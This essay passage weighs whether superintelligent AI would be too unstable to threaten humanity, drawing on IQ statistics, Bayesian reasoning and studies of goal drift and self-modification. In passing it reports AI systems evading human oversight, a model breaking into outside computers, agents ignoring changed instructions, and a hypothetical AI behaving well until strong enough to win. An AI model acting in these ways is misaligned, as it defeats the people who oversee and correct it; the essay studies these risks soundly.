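They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but humanity survives as long as one slice blocks the danger. They estimate the risk by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on.

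Cappelen and colleagues don't give instability a slice of its own, and its three versions belong in different places. The self-absorbed machine fits best under alignment, which they define to include AIs that are merely indifferent to people. A machine too ineffective to threaten anyone comes close to a technical plateau, because they define "extremely powerful" by the ability to threaten humanity's survival. The third version is a powerful, hostile system that breaks down whenever it tries to do harm. They briefly consider this possibility but treat it as incredible good luck.

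Dung, in a commentary on the paper, objects that the method tends to overestimate the risk, because there may be other survival stories nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth category for "everything else" would not solve this, because nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario they haven't considered. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will miss a party, where you can probably think of the likely reasons even if you don't think of every one.

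Suppose each of the four stories has a 50% chance of failing if those before it have failed. The risk of disaster is then 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6.3%. Adding instability as a fifth story with a 20% chance of working would reduce the risk to 5%. Even 20% may be too high, because instability matters only after the other four stories have failed. By then, a system has become powerful enough to threaten humanity, acquired a reason to do so and got past the people watching it, and an unstable system would be unlikely to get that far.

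Instability might help more in a story that Dung thinks the paper neglects, in which there are many superhuman AIs and none can take over because the others would stop it. Erratic AIs might be especially bad at forming alliances against humanity. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that rival AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and humanity might not survive the fight.

Instability would also have to last to protect humanity. Cappelen and colleagues are interested in whether humanity survives for thousands of years, and small risks add up over that time. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone builds a stable superintelligence with a dangerous goal, the chance of this happening is about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and almost 100% over a thousand years. Only a permanent barrier would prevent this, such as a law of intelligence that applies to every possible design. If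 instability is just a difficult engineering problem, it might give researchers some years to improve alignment and oversight, but many of them would spend those years trying to make superintelligence stable.

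## Why the claim is hard to test in advance

No superintelligence exists yet, so researchers cannot examine one to find out whether instability is an unavoidable result of intelligence or an engineering fault. They have to reason from people, animals and present AI systems, all of which differ from a superintelligence in important ways.

### Too few people at the top

On a bell curve, an IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 31,600 scores that high. The Norwegian study of mental disorders covered 272,351 men, so it probably included about nine who would.

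| IQ | How rare it is | Expected among 272,351 people | Expected among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 6,200 | 187 million |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 370 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 9 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.08 | 2,350 |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0003 | 8 |

Nordmo and colleagues could not have distinguished the nine men from the others in their top category, because it held roughly 10,900 men. Even if all nine had a disorder, the category's rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.07%.

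Exact scores would not have helped much. The armed forces put the test's reliability at 0.77, where 1 would mean that scores contain no random error. A man who scored 160 on such a test would have an expected true score of about 146 (100 + 0.77 × 60), because the highest scorers tend to have been lucky on the day. Nine men are also too few to reveal anything but an enormous effect. If the rate of disorders doubled from 10% to 20% at an IQ of 160, a study would need about 85 men at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To find them, researchers would have to test about 2.7 million men.

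Talent searches find extremely intelligent people more efficiently, but they reintroduce selection bias. Even a perfect survey of everyone alive would include no one as intelligent as a superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds the most intelligent living person.

### Ranks without a unit

IQ scores rank people against each other. Test designers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of people. Like finishing positions in a race, the scores show who did better but not by how much. "Ten times smarter" therefore has no meaning on this scale. Neither does an IQ of 1,000, which would be 60 standard deviations above the average. We would expect only one person in about 10<sup>784</sup> to rank that high.

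If success rises with intelligence and then falls, that threshold will appear on any scale that keeps people in the same order. A plateau depends more on the choice of scale, because stretching or compressing the top of the scale changes how flat the curve looks.

But the lack of a unit is a serious problem for extrapolation. Suppose that people with IQs of 160 were slightly less stable than people with IQs of 145. To predict how unstable a superintelligence would be, we would need to know how many steps of that size separate it from a person, and we can't work that out from IQ scores. METR's time horizons do have a unit, since 27 hours is 27 times as long as one hour. But a model that can complete tasks 27 times as long is not necessarily 27 times as intelligent.

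### A shared ancestry

Every person and animal in the studies inherited a brain from ancestors who lived long enough to reproduce. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that machines did not. Machines also have different needs, and their goals come from their makers. A doctor who tested a drug on thousands of members of one family would learn a lot about that family but much less about everyone else. Similarly, as evidence about minds in general, the 272,351 Norwegians are closer to one observation than to 272,351 independent ones.

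This weakens the evidence on both sides. The good mental health of intelligent Norwegians does not show that an intelligent machine would be stable, nor would a link between intelligence and bipolar disorder show that the machine would be unstable. Findings about humans and animals apply best to machines when they depend on the task rather than the body, as with the bird deciding when to leave a bush.

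AI systems also fail in ways that nobody would predict from human failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program mislabels them. Some critics concluded that the programs had never learned the concepts. Ilyas and colleagues then showed in 2019 that these seemingly senseless mistakes were consistent responses to real features of the images that people can't see.

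Researchers who look for despair or idle contemplation in a superintelligence could therefore miss a breakdown that resembles nothing in human psychology, or mistake sound but alien reasoning for a breakdown.

### Whether an AI has one level of intelligence

The threshold claim assumes that we can place minds on a line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. No single way of weighting the many possible goals and environments is uniquely correct, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because skill at their puzzles may go with other abilities in people but not in machines.

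Suppose two AI systems have these scores out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Practical judgement | Average with equal weights | Average if judgement counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 61.3 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

Suppose also that A breaks down more often than B. With equal weights, A is the more intelligent system and the less stable one, as the threshold claim predicts. If judgement counts for half, B is more intelligent as well as more stable, though neither system has changed. Real systems can be just as uneven. Claude Mythos 5 was skilled enough to break into outside computers but poor at recognising that they were real.

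The difficulty shrinks when one system is better at everything, because it then ranks higher however we weight the tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which examines how alien the minds of language models might be, notes that approaches like Legg and Hutter's allow this kind of comparison. We can compare even a radically non-human system with people in reasoning, planning and learning. If a machine exceeded the best human minds in nearly all kinds of thinking, almost any sensible weighting would rank it above us.

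Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that is far ahead of people in many areas but still has gaps is more likely than one without gaps. If they are right, defenders of the threshold claim should say which ability they mean. For example, researchers can test whether agents that plan further ahead become less stable without agreeing on a single measure of intelligence.

### A threshold that could be anywhere

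Suppose a defender says that the threshold lies somewhere above every system built so far. This defender expects today's models to become steadily more reliable, and so does someone who thinks there is no threshold. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs, tells us what to make of the models' progress:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a threshold ÷ chance of the evidence if there isn't)

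If the evidence is equally likely under both views, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave the threshold a 30% chance before AI agents learned to run a simulated vending machine for a year should still give it 30% afterwards.

The situation is different if the defender commits to a range. For example, a defender might divide the scale of capability into ten bands, give a 50% chance that there is a threshold, and consider every band equally likely to contain it. Once AI has passed three bands without breaking down, seven-tenths of the original 50% remains. The chance of a threshold is then 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%. After nine bands, it is about 9%.

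A defender can avoid this loss by always placing the threshold above every existing system, but then no existing system can support the claim either. Gemini's self-criticism and the collapse of the early vending agents would then have happened below the threshold, so they must have had some other cause. A defender cannot consistently count the breakdowns of 2025 in favour of the claim and dismiss the steadier models of 2026 as irrelevant.

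Some people who fear superintelligence have the same problem. If they expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, good behaviour by weaker systems fits their view and the opposite view equally well, so it should not make them more or less confident.

The wireheading version of the threshold claim is easier to test because researchers can give a system access to its own reward.

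### Faults that developers repair

Developers repair unstable models or never release them, so the public record can be misleading even about systems that already exist. Suppose 30% of one generation's candidate models are unstable, and testing catches 95% of these. Of every 100 candidates, the developer releases 70 stable models and 1.5 unstable ones, so about 2.1% of released models are unstable. In the next, more intelligent generation, 60% of candidates are unstable, but testing catches 99% of them. The developer then releases 40 stable models and 0.6 unstable ones, so about 1.5% of released models are unstable. The public would see instability decline even though the share of unstable candidates had doubled.

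Developers' priorities appear to shape the record. Newer agents have improved much more at judging their own chance of success and following rules than at being consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained them for the first two qualities.

Old models also disappear. Stroganov (2026) had to leave Gemini 3 Pro out of one analysis in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* because its base model was no longer available. Researchers who want to compare generations of models in five years may be unable to run the earlier ones.

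Published incidents are biased in the other direction, because people share strange failures more than routine successes. Released models are also the right ones to study for one part of the argument. The threshold claim is reassuring only if nobody repairs the instability, so a long record of successful repairs counts against it, whatever the discarded models were like. But outsiders would need developers to publish how many candidate models failed, and how, to learn whether raw intelligence leads to instability.

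### What researchers could test now

The most direct test is to give successive generations of models the same tasks and see whether the later ones are less coherent. To keep difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hot mess data and found that the choice of measure can reverse the result. A fair test would therefore use several measures and name them beforehand. It would also need reliable answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because they contained errors. The test should also cover models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which would help separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of that training. Graham and colleagues acknowledge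 that their questions may favour models that have had this training, because the answers they consider clear-cut are often the ones developers train models to give.

Long runs test stability more directly. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues measured "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions over time. All the agents they tested drifted more in long runs that required them to adapt under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated one of these tests, a simulated stock market, with newer models. The agents had to maximise a fund's profits while messages urged them to favour low emissions instead. The older GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models kept almost perfectly to the profit goal over 30 steps.

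A threshold in this range would produce the opposite result, but the newer models' stability was fragile. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several of them kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In another test, the researchers changed the agents' goal after 15 steps, and two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old one. This is a form of stability, but it isn't reassuring, because the agent is ignoring new instructions. Thirty steps is also very short compared with running a business for a year.

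Stroganov's experiments are an early test of stability after self-modification. In 54 runs, six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. They tried out each new version and could stop when they saw nothing left to improve. Two Claude models always stopped within ten rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let one of the other runs continue for 101 rounds, and the model kept replacing words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded" and describing the result as a great advance.

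GPT-4o's run looks like practical ineffectiveness, but GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest, stopped in only two of nine runs, so stopping doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. All six models kept endorsing honesty, clarity and curiosity, but Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not whether the models acted on it. The models could also change only their instructions, not their underlying networks. A stronger test would let small, isolated systems alter their own training, then check their behaviour after each round with tests they couldn't edit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a guarantee about one version may not hold once the system has changed how it chooses the next, so the checks would have to continue.

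| Test | Result that would support a threshold | Result that would count against one in the range tested |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks across generations | Beyond some level, stronger models contradict themselves more, in several model families | Stronger models are at least as consistent |
| Long runs | Beyond some level, stronger models lose their goals sooner, even without pressure | Stronger models keep their goals for longer |
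| Repeated self-modification | Beyond some level, stronger models damage themselves in fewer rounds | Stronger models keep both their goals and their abilities for more rounds |

A system that lost its goals but kept its abilities would be unstable without being any weaker.

Both sides would learn more from these tests if they registered their predictions in advance. For example, a defender might predict that models with a time horizon of 200 hours will abandon more tasks of a given difficulty than models with a time horizon of 20 hours. Suppose this has an 80% chance of being true if the defender's theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A reader who gave the theory a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to about 67% if the prediction succeeds and lower it to about 5% if it fails. The prediction could be tested in about ten months if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months,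 which would take them from 27 hours to 200.

### How to treat an untested reassurance

Governments and companies have to make decisions before these results come in. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) deals with a similar problem, how to use an argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely when the argument itself may be wrong. The total risk has two parts:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

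When an argument implies that a risk is tiny, most of the risk usually comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. A physicist put the probability of such a disaster below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. But if the safety assessment has even a 1% chance of containing an error, that chance determines almost all of the upper limit on the risk.

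An upper limit is not an estimate, and the collider would probably have been harmless even if the assessment was wrong. The threshold claim is in a weaker position because, if it is wrong, all the original reasons to fear superintelligence remain. Suppose a minister thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a threshold and 0.1% with a protective one. If the minister gives the whole argument a 24% chance of being sound, the overall risk is 0.24 × 0.1% + 0.76 × 10%, or about 7.6%. Even at 90% confidence, the risk would be about 1.1%, 11 times the 0.1% risk with a protective threshold.

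*Probing the Improbable* recommends looking for testable predictions and for independent arguments that lead to the same estimate. The three versions of the threshold claim don't work well as independent arguments, because they predict different failures and only some of those failures would make a machine harmless.

Defenders can fairly reply that the probability of catastrophe is also untested, and that precautions can do harm, such as delaying useful medicines. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in managing risk. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and doing nothing is also a choice. The paper's principle is that the worse the possible outcome, the less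 evidence we should need before taking a risk seriously.

Taken too far, this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reasoning suggests that when a mistake would be irreversible, reassurances should meet a stricter standard than warnings. A minister could reasonably lower their estimate of the risk a little because of the threshold claim, and fund tests that might strengthen the claim, but should not drop a safeguard because of it. Anyone who wants to give the claim more weight should first say at what level of capability they expect AI to start failing.
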